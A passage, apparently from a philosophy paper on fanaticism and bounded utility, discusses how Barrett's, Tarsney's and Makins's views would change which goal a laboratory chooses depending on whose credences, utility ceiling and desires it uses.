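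Barrett replies that his resistance to fanaticism grows stronger on reflection, so poor first intuitions can't explain it. He argues that the objections to moderate views either apply only to the less plausible ones or apply to fanatics as well. He doesn't claim to know which moderate theory is right. Which one is right matters a great deal for the laboratory, because with humanity's credences the ceiling of 100 favours Y and the cutoff of 0.00001 favours X.

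Tarsney defends a position in between, on which rationality permits a range of attitudes to such gambles. An agent may, for example, maximize the expectation of any bounded utility function that increases with value. He rejects both strict fanaticism and the policy of always preferring a sure improvement to a small enough change in the probability of something far better. Suppose an agent with that policy faces a million equally likely states of the world. If every state becomes one unit better and then one state becomes a million units worse, she may count the result as an improvement, since the large loss has only a one-in-a-million chance of mattering. But if this happens once for each state, every state gains a million units and loses a million, so a million supposed improvements leave her where she started. The view that attracts Barrett seems open to the same problem if an agent always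 measures differences from her current position.

Tarsney sets moral uncertainty aside in this argument. If his view also applies to moral uncertainty, the laboratory may use many different ceilings, which lead to different goals.

| Ceiling on utility | Designers | Humanity | Idealized agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | X | Y | Y |
| 100,000 | X | X | Y |
| 1,000,000,000 | X | X | X |

Each row uses the same credences and stakes. Whose credences the laboratory uses matters a great deal with a ceiling of 100, but not with a ceiling of a billion. If rationality doesn't determine the ceiling, someone's attitude to risk has to, and that person needn't be the credence holder. For example, the laboratory could combine humanity's credences with the designers' ceiling, and people who had agreed to the credences might reasonably object to the ceiling.

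Makins would replace a theory's own stakes with the agent's desires, which he doesn't think rationality requires to be purely moral. The calculation would then depend on still more of the agent's psychology. Suppose that, conditional on F, a credence holder wants X only 150 units more than Y because she also cares about her own survival. If her desires conditional on M match M's stakes, she chooses X only when her credence in F is above 0.4. A more selfless person might choose X even if both had a credence in F of only one in a million. The laboratory would therefore have to decide whose self-interest to include, as well as whose credences to use.
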